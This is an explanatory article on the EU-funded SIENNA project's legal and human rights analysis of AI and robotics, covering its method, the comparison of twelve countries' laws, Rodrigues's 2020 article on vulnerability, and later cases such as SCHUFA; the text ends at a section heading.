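# The SIENNA project's legal and human rights analysis of AI and robotics

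## What was SIENNA's legal analysis of AI and robotics, and how did it look for gaps in the law?

SIENNA was a European research project on the ethics and law of three fields: human genomics, human enhancement, and artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. The name is short for "Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact". The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme funded the project, which ran from October 2017 to March 2021 with eleven core partners and two associates. Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, coordinated it. The deputy coordinator was Trilateral Research, a UK company, where Rowena Rodrigues led the legal work on AI and robotics.

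The main product of that legal work is SIENNA's *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for AI and robotics*, published in 2019 as deliverable D4.2, one of the reports the project had to submit to the European Commission. Rodrigues wrote it with Konrad Siemaszko and Zuzanna Warso of the Polish Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, and 24 other researchers contributed. The report describes how international law, EU law and the law of twelve countries dealt with AI and robots at the time, and where the authors thought that law fell short.

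D4.2 came midway through a series of SIENNA publications. In April 2018, *The consortium's methodological handbook* (Rodrigues, Broadhead and colleagues, 2018) set out a method for all three fields, with Warso leading on the legal part. National researchers wrote their country reports during the rest of that year. After D4.2, Rodrigues published an article on gaps and vulnerabilities in the *Journal of Responsible Technology* (2020). In July 2020, *Recommendations for the enhancement of the existing legal frameworks* (D5.6; Siemaszko, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) proposed changes to the law. SIENNA then published two short policy briefs, *Enhancing EU legal frameworks for AI & robotics* (2020) in December for the EU institutions and *Responsible AI and robotics* (2021) in February for national governments and regulators. In March 2021, the project's last month, *Report on adapting methods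 for legal analysis of emerging technologies* (D6.2; Siemaszko, Kalisz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed and revised the method itself, so SIENNA's findings on AI law all predate the revised method.

### Which law the project studied

Rodrigues and colleagues planned to work at three levels. The international level covered the United Nations and regional bodies: the Council of Europe (which is separate from the EU and drew up the European Convention on Human Rights), the Organization of American States and the African Union. EU law had its own level because the EU can act only where its member states have given it the power. For each problem, the researchers therefore had to ask whether the EU could legislate on it.

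The plan named thirteen countries for the national-level analysis. Eight were in the EU at the time: Sweden, the Netherlands, the UK, Germany, France, Greece, Spain and Poland. The others were the United States, Brazil, Japan, China and South Africa. D4.2 covers twelve countries. Japan seems to be the one left out, since the listed authors and contributors are from institutions in the other twelve, and none is from Chuo University, the Japanese associate.

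At every level, "law" included both hard law, which is binding, such as statutes and treaties, and soft law, which also comes from public law-making bodies but is not binding, such as resolutions, recommendations and guidelines. The project classed a company's own ethics code as self-regulation rather than law. Soft law can still matter a good deal in practice. For example, Siemaszko and colleagues rely on a UN committee's non-binding general comment on the right to health to argue that states must protect consumers from manufacturers whose practices damage health.

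### The handbook's method

The approach assumes that people should develop and use new technology only in ways consistent with fundamental rights and human dignity. Rodrigues and colleagues started there mainly because all three technologies affect human rights and because Europe has already committed itself to those rights through the EU and the Council of Europe. This starting point is also practical, since a lawyer can reason from general rights even where no statute names the technology. But it affects which gaps researchers find. Someone who started from economic growth would look for other gaps, such as old rules that keep useful products off the market.

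The researchers were first to draw up a list of legal issues from the academic literature and the technology survey that SIENNA (2018) completed that April. As an aid, they could fill in a "human rights matrix", a table of established rights and technologies in which each entry marks a right that a technology might harm or help. The rights came first of all from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two UN covenants of 1966.

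After identifying the issues, the researchers examined international and EU law. They asked which bodies had a mandate to act on an issue, what hard and soft law those bodies had already made, and why they had made it.

SIENNA then turned to individual countries. The national researchers all worked from common questions so that their answers would be comparable, and Rodrigues tested these questions on her own country report in June 2018. The finished version, Rodrigues (2019), in *Law, AI and robotics*, shows that researchers had to report whether AI or robotics had led to changes in constitutional or human rights, whether anyone had tried to pass new legislation, for example to grant robots legal personhood, and whether there were new regulators. They also had to report what the highest courts had decided and what further changes official sources foresaw. The answers describe the situation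 at the time of the research. Nishi, Holland and Bavitz, in *Law, AI and robotics*, present their report on the United States as an initial attempt at mapping, and its content ends in the summer of 2018.

The researchers compared the national reports with each other (horizontal comparison) and compared national law with international law and human rights standards (vertical comparison). As the final step, they identified gaps in the law, which then informed the recommendations.

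SIENNA used three methods of legal research across these steps. The doctrinal method, which most lawyers use most of the time, involves finding the sources on a point, interpreting them, and setting out how the law reads as a system. For example, Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbids anyone who provides a service to the public from discriminating by refusing that service. Rodrigues concludes that the Act covers algorithmic bias, though it never mentions algorithms.

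The functional method starts from a practical problem and asks how each legal system would solve it. The handbook's example is whether parents may lawfully give cognitive enhancers to healthy children. A hypothetical example for robotics is a delivery robot that knocks somebody down. One country may deal with this through compulsory insurance and another through its rules on defective products, and a researcher who compared only statutes that mention robots would miss both.

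Law-in-context research studies a law's context as well as its text. In SIENNA, that context came mainly from the project's other work, such as its public opinion surveys and its study of ethics codes. The British material shows why such context can be useful to a lawyer. The Data Protection Act 2018 gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to automated decisions, but the government's position was that each business could decide whether and how to tell consumers that it was using AI. Rodrigues points out that people cannot make much use of this right if they do not know that a machine is deciding about them.

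The handbook also considers sorting rules by the attitude behind them, using a scheme by the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. In his scheme, a utilitarian rule promotes a technology, a dignitarian rule prohibits something to protect people at risk, and a rights-based rule leaves room for private choice.

### Four issues for close study

AI and robotics raise far more legal questions than a dozen small national teams could answer in a few months, so the SIENNA team picked four to study closely. The two on AI were algorithmic bias and discrimination, including automated decision-making, and intellectual property in works made by AI systems. The two on robotics were whether the law gives robots their own legal status ("electronic personhood") and who is liable for damage that a robot causes.

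In a footnote to the UK report, Rodrigues gives three criteria for choosing issues: how prominent an issue was in international and regional discussions of law and policy, how prevalent it was in policy and academic debate, and how much it could affect ethical values and human rights.

Prominence and prevalence are nearly the same test, and both favour issues that people already argue about. That probably helped robot personhood get onto the list. Police use of decision algorithms was not listed separately, although Rodrigues reports growing attention to it in Britain and calls for regulation. The four listed issues are the ones on which the countries can best be compared, and the list is not a ranking of dangers.

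### What the project thought of its own method

For D6.2, the three legal studies' main authors assessed their own work by answering a common set of questions about how the method had worked. Rodrigues assessed the part on AI and robotics. Two outside scholars, Brownsword and Ronald Leenes of Tilburg University, reviewed the report, though Brownsword had also reviewed the legal part of the handbook.

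Siemaszko and colleagues concluded that the general steps had worked in very different fields, from genomics, which has mature legislation, to human enhancement, which regulators had paid much less attention to. But the handbook left a lot to the researchers. They had no specific guidance on how to pick the key issues from the many in the literature, and no advice on whether to study AI as a whole or divide it into parts, and if so which ones. They also had little help in judging whether existing law was adequate.

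This is a bit harsh on the choice of issues, because the 2018 handbook did list factors to weigh: coverage in the literature and possibly in case law, political priorities, impact on society and its values, novelty, and controversy. The criteria in the UK footnote look like a selection from that list. The handbook also named ways to narrow a field, by product, area of use, stage of development or legal issue. It had no rule for when the factors conflict.

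The criticism about adequacy seems fair and is the most relevant to D4.2. D4.2 identifies gaps in the law using a handbook that had no test for what counts as a gap, so its findings on gaps rest largely on the judgement of the lawyers who wrote the report.

### The revised method

The revised method has four steps: set the scope, identify the issues, analyse the law on those issues, and assess whether that law is adequate.

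To set the scope of the analysis, Siemaszko and colleagues use a scheme from Brey's work on the ethics of emerging technology that divides a field into three levels. The technology level covers issues that arise in all or nearly all uses, the product level covers issues specific to a particular artefact or procedure, and the application level covers issues that come from a certain use, by certain people, in a certain setting. With a care robot, for example, the question of who is responsible for the acts of a machine that learns belongs to the technology level, and whether this model can lift a patient without injury belongs to the product level. Using the robot on a ward for people with dementia raises application-level questions about health law and consent. A study of the technology level alone would be too abstract to be useful, while a study of single cases alone could miss what they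 have in common.

They also warn against studying only new issues. A lawyer who did so would miss the mining of cobalt for batteries, the environmental impact of processing training data and the market power of large IT companies, because none of these is unique to AI.

Identifying the issues now means asking which human rights a technology may affect, and researchers consider ordinary legal questions through the rights they relate to. Product safety relates to the right to health, liability to the right to an effective remedy, and intellectual property to the right to property and the right to benefit from science. At this stage, researchers only identify the relevant rights. A matter can fall within the scope of a right without violating it, because most rights allow justified restrictions. Besides reading the academic literature, the authors want researchers to read reports from civil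 society organisations and interview experts, including people who know a problem from having worked on it, such as members of campaign groups. This is meant to identify risks to disadvantaged people that scholars and officials have overlooked.

The third step, the analysis of the law, starts from the observation that new technology is rarely unregulated. Product safety, liability, data protection and consumer laws apply to most products, even those the laws don't mention. If there are too many issues to cover, researchers can narrow the list by how severely and how likely each is to affect human rights, how it affects vulnerable groups, and how soon the harm would occur, with present or near harms ahead of distant and speculative ones. The authors cite Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk, who argued in 2020 that the debate about rights for robots draws attention away from the harm AI systems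 already do to people. By that standard, robot personhood might not have been included in the list of four.

The last step defines a legal gap, which the handbook did not do. A gap exists where existing law is no longer "fit for purpose", meaning that applying the rules to the technology fails to achieve what they are for. Siemaszko and colleagues illustrate this with a joke told by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes about a Vermont justice of the peace. One farmer had sued another for breaking a churn, and the justice found nothing about churns in the statutes, so he decided for the defendant. The lack of a law that names a technology is not in itself a gap, just as the lack of a churn statute was not. SIENNA had reasoned similarly in the December 2020 policy brief, where it wrote that EU law on data protection and product liability applied to AI in principle but still had gaps.

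This purpose may be that of a single rule or of the whole legal order, whose purposes include protecting human rights. A rule can therefore achieve its own purpose and still be defective if it leaves people's rights unprotected.

A law can fail to achieve its purpose by covering too little or too much. It is under-inclusive when it leaves out conduct it must cover to achieve that purpose. Weak enforcement can also make a law under-inclusive, when a technology makes breaches harder or more expensive to detect. The British right against automated decisions could be an example if people could not tell when to invoke it. A law is over-inclusive when it restricts valuable activity unnecessarily, perhaps because the harm that justified the restriction has gone. A duty to keep both hands on the wheel would become over-inclusive if cars came to steer more safely on their own. Over-enforcement can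 also make a law over-inclusive, for example when cheap automatic detection leads to a rule being enforced well beyond its purpose.

The method answers the criticism about the level of abstraction. It mostly answers the criticism about the choice of issues, since severity, vulnerable groups and timing are better guides than the volume of debate. Still, researchers may also choose the most debated issues or the most neglected ones, so two careful teams could produce different lists. The method only partly answers the criticism about adequacy. It gives researchers a question to ask, but laws often serve several conflicting purposes, and no threshold fixes how badly a rule must fail before the failure counts as a gap. Siemaszko and colleagues sensibly recommend judging case by case, and they warn against both declaring the law outdated too quickly and insisting that old rules will always be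 adequate. This leaves a lot to the person judging. They tried the method only in two brief studies, on augmented reality and 3D printing, which they offered as illustrations.

Trilateral used a similar outline in TechEthos, an EU-funded project of 2021 to 2023 on climate engineering, neurotechnologies and extended reality. In *Analysis of international and EU law and policies*, Santiago, Howkins and colleagues (2022), including Rodrigues and Warso, again searched hard and soft law for gaps, but they used a checklist of things, actions, people and places to identify issues. In *Comparative Analysis of National Legal Case Studies*, Vinders, Howkins and colleagues (2022) then studied three countries for each technology.

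## What did the comparison of twelve countries find?

The comparison covered Brazil, China, France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, the UK and the US. In their July 2020 recommendations, Siemaszko, Rodrigues and colleagues noted that none of the national researchers had reported a major change to constitutional or human rights legislation in direct response to AI or robotics. They added that existing laws might still be inadequate, for example in protecting against discrimination, and that there were some calls for new regulators.

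The finding leaves out laws that protect fundamental rights and affect AI but were not a direct response to it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts automated decisions, had just begun to apply in the eight countries that were then in the EU, and Brazil passed its own data protection law in August 2018. Counting amendments also misses changes made through the courts. In the US country report, *Ethics and Governance of AI and Robotics*, Bavitz, Holland and Nishi (2018) thought a formal amendment to the US Constitution extremely unlikely. But they expected judges to have to decide how the Constitution applies to computer-generated speech, police robots and risk-scoring algorithms, and they thought such rulings would in effect amend people's rights.

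The detail below comes mainly from the British country report, with the rest from the reports on the US and Brazil and the published summary of the French report. Readers can't infer from these how the law in other countries, such as Poland or China, dealt with the four issues SIENNA picked.

### Bias and automated decisions

For biased algorithms in Britain, Rodrigues looked mainly to the Equality Act 2010. Section 29 covers services to the public, whether paid or unpaid, and the exercise of public functions. She cites the lawyer Roger Bickerstaff, who took it to include free online services such as search engines and marketplaces. The Act also forbids indirect discrimination, where a rule that is the same for everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. For example, if a lender's scoring system never asked about ethnicity but marked down certain postcodes, it would probably be unlawful unless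 the lender could justify the rule.

Proving this is harder. Two barristers, Robin Allen and Dee Masters, suggested that people could use their data protection right to see the data held on them, find out whether a data set was discriminatory, and sue under the Equality Act. This may help in some cases, but the right gives people only their own data, and bias usually shows up only when somebody compares many people's results.

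The Court of Appeal has since confirmed that the Act applies to the use of algorithms, though under a different section. In *Bridges* (2020), it ruled that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to check whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. Parliament has loosened the rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organisations fully automate more of their significant decisions, provided that people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter limits now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

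The US had few legal protections against unfair algorithms in 2018 even though the problem was fairly well documented there. Bavitz and colleagues name credit scoring as the exception, but describe the protection in that area as limited.

Credit scoring was also the main example in the country report on Brazil. De Araujo, Dias and Pompermayer (2019) described how credit bureaus could use people's habits and health to score them, while those people often had no chance to show that the score was wrong. Under Brazil's new data protection law, a company must explain the criteria behind an automated decision on request. If it refuses, citing trade secrecy, the national authority may audit the system for discrimination. De Araujo and colleagues doubted that this would work, since even a system's operators may be unable to explain its decisions.

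### Works and inventions made by AI

British law is unusual in protecting works that have no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating it. For an image generator, this could be the user who types the prompt or the company that runs the system. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a dispute over an arcade pool game, the High Court held that the game's designer, not the player, was the author of the images on the screen.

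Rodrigues also reports a warning from the law firm Clifford Chance that if a system becomes autonomous enough, there may be nobody who made the necessary arrangements. The work would then have no author and so no copyright. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government consulted on abolishing this protection, but section 9(3) still appears to be in force in late 2026.

The UK had no such rule for patents. Two specialists whom Rodrigues cites, Katharine Stephens and Toby Bond, pointed out that the law treated inventing as something only humans do. If an AI was named as the inventor, the invention might therefore fall into the public domain. Naming a person instead would credit someone who had not invented it. They advised companies to settle ownership by contract.

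The Supreme Court decided the point in December 2023, in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents*. Stephen Thaler had named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor in two patent applications. The court held that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to the patents. A contract can therefore settle who owns a patent only if the invention has a human inventor. Thaler had insisted that he was not the inventor, so the ruling does not stop people from patenting what they invent with AI as a tool.

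US law had barely addressed AI-made works in 2018. The US Copyright Office began studying them in early 2023 and published the first part of its findings in July 2024, according to Legal 500, a guide to law firms. In March 2025 a federal appeals court ruled, in another of Thaler's cases, that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, so Britain protects some works that the US does not.

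De Araujo and colleagues found that Brazilian intellectual property law did not deal with works created by AI. But they cite only the industrial property law of 1996, which covers such things as patents and trade marks. Brazil's separate copyright statute, Law 9.610 of 1998, does bear on the question, because it defines an author as a natural person.

### The legal status of robots

None of the four countries gave robots a legal status of their own. For Britain, Rodrigues describes an indirect route proposed in 2017 by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern and five co-authors. It uses the limited liability partnership (LLP), a type of business that is a legal person separate from its members. Two companies would set up an LLP and agree in its founding contract to treat whatever an autonomous system does as an act of the LLP. The system would not be a legal person, but in practice it could decide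 what the LLP buys, sells or signs. Setting up an LLP is routine. Bayern and his co-authors thought nothing in principle prevented the agreement about the system's acts, but they accepted that it was speculative and, as far as they knew, untested.

The issue is more fundamental in France because French law is based on a division between subjects of law, such as people and companies, which can hold rights, and objects of law, which cannot. Sciences Po's researchers, who wrote the French country report, explain that whether a robot is a subject or an object also affects who owns the works it makes and who is liable for the damage it causes. Only a few French experts wanted to give smart systems legal personality, and most saw no reason to change the division for now.

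In *Robotics law*, Albaric and Juncker (2022) offer a practical reason for leaving the law unchanged: French labour and liability law already seemed able to deal with robots. French law has no category for robots and treats them as machines or things. In their abstract, they describe this body of law as fragmented but effective, and warn that reformers may forget what it can already do. France now also applies the EU's AI Act, which regulates those who make and use AI systems without giving the systems legal personality.

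The Brazilian debate was about chatbots. One firm, Hurst, used Facebook chatbots to advise people on consumer, tax or labour law, then bought those people's right to sue in return for a share of any compensation. The Brazilian bar association objected that its rules forbid lawyers to sign petitions they have not drafted themselves, and in July 2018 it set up a commission to propose rules. The dispute seems to be mostly about who may practise law, though De Araujo and colleagues treat it as a question about the legal status of robots.

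### Who pays when a robot does damage

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is the clearest case in these reports of a legislature making new liability rules for a machine. If an insured car hits a cyclist while driving itself, the car's insurer must compensate the cyclist first and can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, such as the manufacturer. The cyclist does not have to work out what went wrong in the software, because the Act leaves that dispute to the insurer, which is much better able to pursue it. The compensation can be reduced if the cyclist was partly to blame.

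The Act also covers the person in the driving seat, which ordinary compulsory insurance does not. But the insurer can limit or refuse payment to a policyholder who altered the software in breach of the policy or failed to install a safety-critical update. Public bodies that don't have to insure their vehicles, such as police forces and health trusts, must pay as owners.

Rodrigues concluded that there was now a clear framework for liability. The Act did set one out, but it applied only to vehicles on an official list, which was still empty when Parliament returned to the subject in 2024. By then the law commissions had finished the review of automated vehicles that Rodrigues describes as under way. The resulting Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the rule that the insurer pays first but replaces the list with a system of authorisation. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle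 drives, and the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for it. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 it is only partly in place.

For other robots, British victims had to rely on consumer law, product liability and negligence. Rodrigues gives the example of a patient who died after robot-assisted heart surgery in Newcastle in 2015. The coroner found that the patient had died partly because of the robotic assistance, and a key issue was the lead surgeon's lack of training on the robot. Rodrigues calls this a clear-cut case of negligence. She may well be right, but the coroner's ruling does not establish negligence, because an inquest cannot decide civil liability.

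US law also dealt with robots through general product liability and tort law (the law of civil wrongs), while discussion continued about autonomous vehicles. In Brazil, a robot's owner, its developer or the company that marketed it could be liable, depending partly on the contract. In May 2017, Brazil's aviation agency banned autonomous civilian drones and made the operator of a civilian drone liable for any damage.

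### Police algorithms and the case for waiting

Besides the four issues, Rodrigues added a section on algorithms in policing, which she saw as at the forefront of British legal debate. Police could use them to forecast crime across an area, link pieces of intelligence, or assess the risk an individual poses. Marion Oswald and Jamie Grace estimated in a 2016 study that 14% of UK forces used algorithmic analysis or decision-making for intelligence work. In 2018 the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank, called for minimum standards of transparency and for the police inspectorate to check that forces met them. Experts told a Law Society inquiry that the data could reflect past discrimination, and that tools meant to support officers' decisions might end up making those decisions.

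Rodrigues also thought that British debate focused too much on privacy and data protection. She wanted more attention to other rights, including the rights to life, liberty and freedom of thought. This criticism seems fair. For example, a wrong risk score from a police algorithm could affect whether someone is held in custody.

Even so, Rodrigues recommended caution about new laws, because hasty regulation can do harm and because the law had adapted to earlier technologies. The Law Society of England and Wales had also favoured waiting, telling a House of Lords committee that AI was still in its infancy and that it would be better to see whether there were real gaps. But the Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action to prevent injustice from continuing, and the law firm Bristows argued that strict regulation can build public trust, as it has in aviation. Rodrigues was open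 to new laws where monitoring showed a need, perhaps sector by sector. In its policy brief of February 2021, SIENNA still advised governments against "jumping the gun on new regulation".

British governments have been cautious for longer than she may have expected. As of late 2026, the UK has no general AI act. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but Parliament has not passed any.

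Britain deliberately left AI to the regulators of each sector. The US had no cohesive federal policy, which Bavitz and colleagues saw as its greatest regulatory challenge. They found no national AI regulator and a patchwork of state and local rules, a disproportionate number of which covered drones and other autonomous devices. Private industry standards strongly influenced how the technology developed. Bavitz and colleagues thought a national policy extremely unlikely in the near or medium term, and wanted transparency in automated decisions to be a top priority. The patchwork lasted well beyond 2018. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

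Brazil has no general AI statute yet either. But Puppe warns in *Legal Landscapes* that companies should not treat the country as unregulated, because its data protection law covers most commercially relevant AI systems.

### How complete were the searches?

The British report covers the law only up to 6 December 2018, a few months later than the American one. For significant judgments on human rights, the British search included only decisions of the highest courts. Keyword searches of the Supreme Court's website found nothing specific to AI or robots, and wider searches found cases such as a dispute over a robotic lawnmower patent and another over an internet domain name involving *Robot Wars*. Keyword searches are a poor fit for a project intended to start from practical problems, since a judgment can matter for AI without mentioning it. The limit to the highest courts is also serious,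 because it would have excluded *Bridges*, which ended in the Court of Appeal.

The US team had a similar problem with state courts. These courts had already heard cases on algorithmic scoring in criminal justice, but none of the cases set a binding federal precedent. Bavitz and colleagues also say they could not search every state's law comprehensively, partly because statutes use so many different names for the technology, such as "personal delivery device" for a delivery robot.

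Rodrigues also makes a mistake about the one human rights judgment she discusses in any detail, *Big Brother Watch v UK*, which was about the mass surveillance of communications that Edward Snowden had revealed. She lists the rights involved as Articles 7, 8 and 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but those are the numbers for private life, data protection and freedom of expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In the Convention, private life is in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10, while Articles 7 and 11 are about retrospective punishment and freedom of assembly. One of the two passages on algorithms that she quotes comes from an earlier review of surveillance and the other from a campaign group's submission, so neither is the court's own reasoning.

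The court's Grand Chamber reheard the case after the 2018 judgment and ruled in May 2021 that Britain's bulk interception regime had violated Articles 8 and 10. It allowed bulk interception only with safeguards at every stage, beginning with authorisation by a body independent of the government.

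## Which problems did Rodrigues's 2020 article identify, and why did it speak of vulnerability?

In *Legal and human rights issues of AI*, Rodrigues (2020) discussed ten issues: algorithmic transparency, cybersecurity vulnerabilities, bias and discrimination, lack of contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision), legal personhood, intellectual property, adverse effects on workers, privacy and data protection, liability for damage, and lack of accountability. These include all four issues on which SIENNA compared countries.

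For each issue, Rodrigues identified existing solutions and the remaining challenges, according to a summary by Pär Segerdahl, editor of the Ethics Blog at Uppsala University. She also argued that international human rights treaties are relevant to most of the ten issues, although they do not mention AI.

### One refused loan, four problems

Opacity, bias, lack of contestability and lack of accountability tend to make each other worse. In an invented example, Marta, a hospital cleaner, applies online for a €4,000 loan to replace the car she drives to work. The lender buys her credit score from a bureau, and the lender's software refuses everyone below a cut-off. Marta has never missed a payment, but the bureau's model lowers the scores of people who move often, and she has moved three times in four years because her landlords kept selling.

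Marta receives only an email refusing the loan. In 2020, the GDPR already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but lawyers disagreed about whether this included the reasons for an individual result. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding. Without knowing the reasons, Marta can hardly show that the decision was wrong, which weakens her right to an effective remedy.

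Opacity can also hide discrimination. Credit scoring assumes that a person will behave as people with similar characteristics did. If an ethnic minority in Marta's city mostly rents on short leases, a penalty for moving house affects that minority most. EU law already prohibited direct and indirect discrimination by ethnic origin or sex in access to services such as loans. The EU's directives covered discrimination by age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in work and training. Even where the law did protect her, Marta would have to suspect the penalty before she could challenge it.

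She could ask for a human to review her case, but she would have little to tell them. Her good payment record is already in the bureau's data. It would help to explain why she moved so often, but she does not know that this matters. It was also unclear in 2020 whether the right to contest an automated decision applied to a bureau that only supplied the score.

The lender and the bureau can then each point to the other, since the bureau calculated the score and the lender made the decision. Neither is likely to find the mistake by itself. A lender learns when a customer fails to repay, but not when it has turned away someone who would have repaid. Without successful complaints, neither company has much reason to look at the penalty for moving house, so the software keeps refusing people like Marta.

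### The other six issues

The EU already had a broad and fairly new privacy law, the GDPR, which requires organisations to collect data for a specific purpose, keep it accurate and use no more than they need. These rules work better for facts collected about a person, such as an address, than for inferences. Marta never told anyone that she was a credit risk. That was a prediction, which is harder to correct than a wrong postcode. The rights at stake are the rights to private life and data protection.

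AI systems also have security weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. An attacker who tampers with the training data can change how a system behaves later, and tiny changes to an image can make a system misread it. A security failure can violate privacy, and in a car or hospital it can threaten the right to life. In 2020, the EU had security rules for essential services and for personal data. Its Cybersecurity Act of 2019 had created a voluntary certification scheme, but no general law required manufacturers to secure the connected products they sold. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 introduced that requirement, with most of its duties starting in December 2027.

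AI can affect whether people have a job and how their employer treats them. Chaudhary and Nidhi (2022), in *Human Rights and Legal Issues in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a hiring algorithm that Amazon abandoned because it favoured men whose applications contained words such as "executed" and "captured". International law protects the right to work and to fair conditions, but it does not guarantee anyone a particular job. The EU has since adopted a directive on platform work, such as food delivery through an app, which requires a human to decide whether to suspend a worker or close their account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive does not cover most offices and warehouses.

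Legal personhood and intellectual property are rather different from the other problems because they concern how the law classifies machines and what they produce. Authors may lose income to AI-made works, which could affect their right to benefit from their own work. Robot personhood could matter to victims if a company used it to avoid paying compensation. But it is hard to name a group that suffers now because the law has not settled whether a robot is a person.

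Liability determines who pays for damage, while accountability determines who must answer for how a system behaves, even if nobody can claim compensation. The EU's 1985 product liability directive covered death, injury and damage to property, and lawyers disagreed about whether it applied to software. Even if it did, Marta could not have used it, because she lost only a loan. She could claim compensation under the GDPR, but she would have to prove that someone had breached it and that the breach had harmed her.

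### What the idea of vulnerability adds

Rodrigues used the idea of vulnerability to connect these concerns and to guide work on reducing harm. Vulnerability here means exposure to harm combined with limited means to resist or recover from it. Its causes may be economic, social, physical or technical, and a person may be vulnerable in several ways at once. People debating AI often describe children, older people, disabled people, ethnic minorities and people on low incomes as vulnerable groups.

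Suppose the lender also refuses Jonas, a surgeon at Marta's hospital who has moved just as often. He has the same rights as Marta and was treated the same way, but he can borrow from his brother or go to the bank that holds his savings. Marta can't get to her night shifts without a car, so she may lose her job, which would lower her score further. A list of rights wouldn't distinguish the two refusals, whereas an analysis of vulnerability would focus on Marta's.

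Segerdahl explains that, besides reducing negative effects, the approach is also meant to develop resilience in vulnerable communities and tackle the root causes of vulnerability. For Marta, resilience might mean a free advice centre that can bring a complaint for her. One root cause of her vulnerability is insecure housing, which no AI law would fix.

Other legal scholars used the idea in the same year. Malgieri and Niklas (2020), in *Vulnerable data subjects*, wrote that discussion of vulnerability had spread from research ethics to consumer law and human rights, and that many people saw it as another way to talk about inequality and power imbalances. Krupiy (2020), in *A vulnerability analysis*, applied vulnerability theory to AI decisions about people, with university admissions as the main example, and concluded that humans should make decisions that involve judging a person's capabilities.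 This goes further than a right to contest a decision, because a candidate would not have to complain first.

### Objections to the idea

The ethicist Carol Levine and several colleagues raised two objections to the term "vulnerable" in 2004, when research ethics committees were using it widely. Guidelines called so many groups vulnerable that almost anyone could qualify, so the term no longer helped a committee decide whom to protect. It also stereotyped whole groups. For instance, a lender that treats all older people as vulnerable may ask a capable 75-year-old to bring a relative to the meeting, or stop offering older people certain loans, supposedly for their own good.

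The American legal theorist Martha Fineman avoids the stigma by treating vulnerability as universal. Everyone has a body that can fall ill and depends on other people and institutions, so in her view vulnerability does not mark out a defective minority. People differ in their resilience, which they get largely from institutions such as families, schools, employers and courts, and the state is therefore responsible for how those institutions distribute it. This answers the charge of stigma well but strengthens the other objection. A regulator with ten inspectors still has to decide where to send them, and if everybody is vulnerable, it needs a further account of who lacks resilience.

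Florencia Luna, an Argentine bioethicist, proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers rather than labels. These layers depend on a person's situation and can come and go. Marta has one because she needs the car for work, another because she rents on short leases, and perhaps a third because she has no other lender to turn to. A permanent lease would remove the second. Luna later gave priority to layers that set off others, as when losing the car leads to losing the job. Malgieri and Niklas favour this layered approach for data protection.

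Luna's account seems the best of these for Rodrigues's purpose, because it can direct help without permanently labelling anyone. But it requires someone to examine each situation, and a lender that investigated every applicant's layers of vulnerability would need to collect a lot of sensitive data. Legislators will probably keep naming groups for that reason. The EU's AI Act combines some of both approaches. It prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it makes imbalances of power a factor in deciding which further uses of AI count as high-risk.

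### Can people now contest an automated decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

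Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had a chance to interpret this article in 2023. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit bureau involved, and its facts are much like those of Marta's case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

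The CJEU ruled that the score itself can be a decision under Article 22. It reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that somebody will repay. SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and the German court had found that a bank receiving a low score almost always refuses the loan, so the score affected OQ significantly. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it generally lacks the information.

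Producing such a score is therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies, and the prohibition binds a company even if the person affected does not invoke Article 22. For Marta, this would settle which company has to explain the score. But the ruling depends on how much weight the lender gives the score. If a loan officer really considers the whole application and the score is only one factor, Article 22 may not apply.

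*SCHUFA* left open how much a company must explain. That question came up in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

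If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law may not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is involved. SCHUFA's reply to OQ would therefore no longer be enough by itself.

Marta might now learn that she would have got the loan if she had moved only once. She could then explain about her landlords. The ruling therefore makes the decision less opaque to her and her right to contest it much more useful. It does less to address bias, because the explanation covers only her own score.

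### The right to explanation in the AI Act

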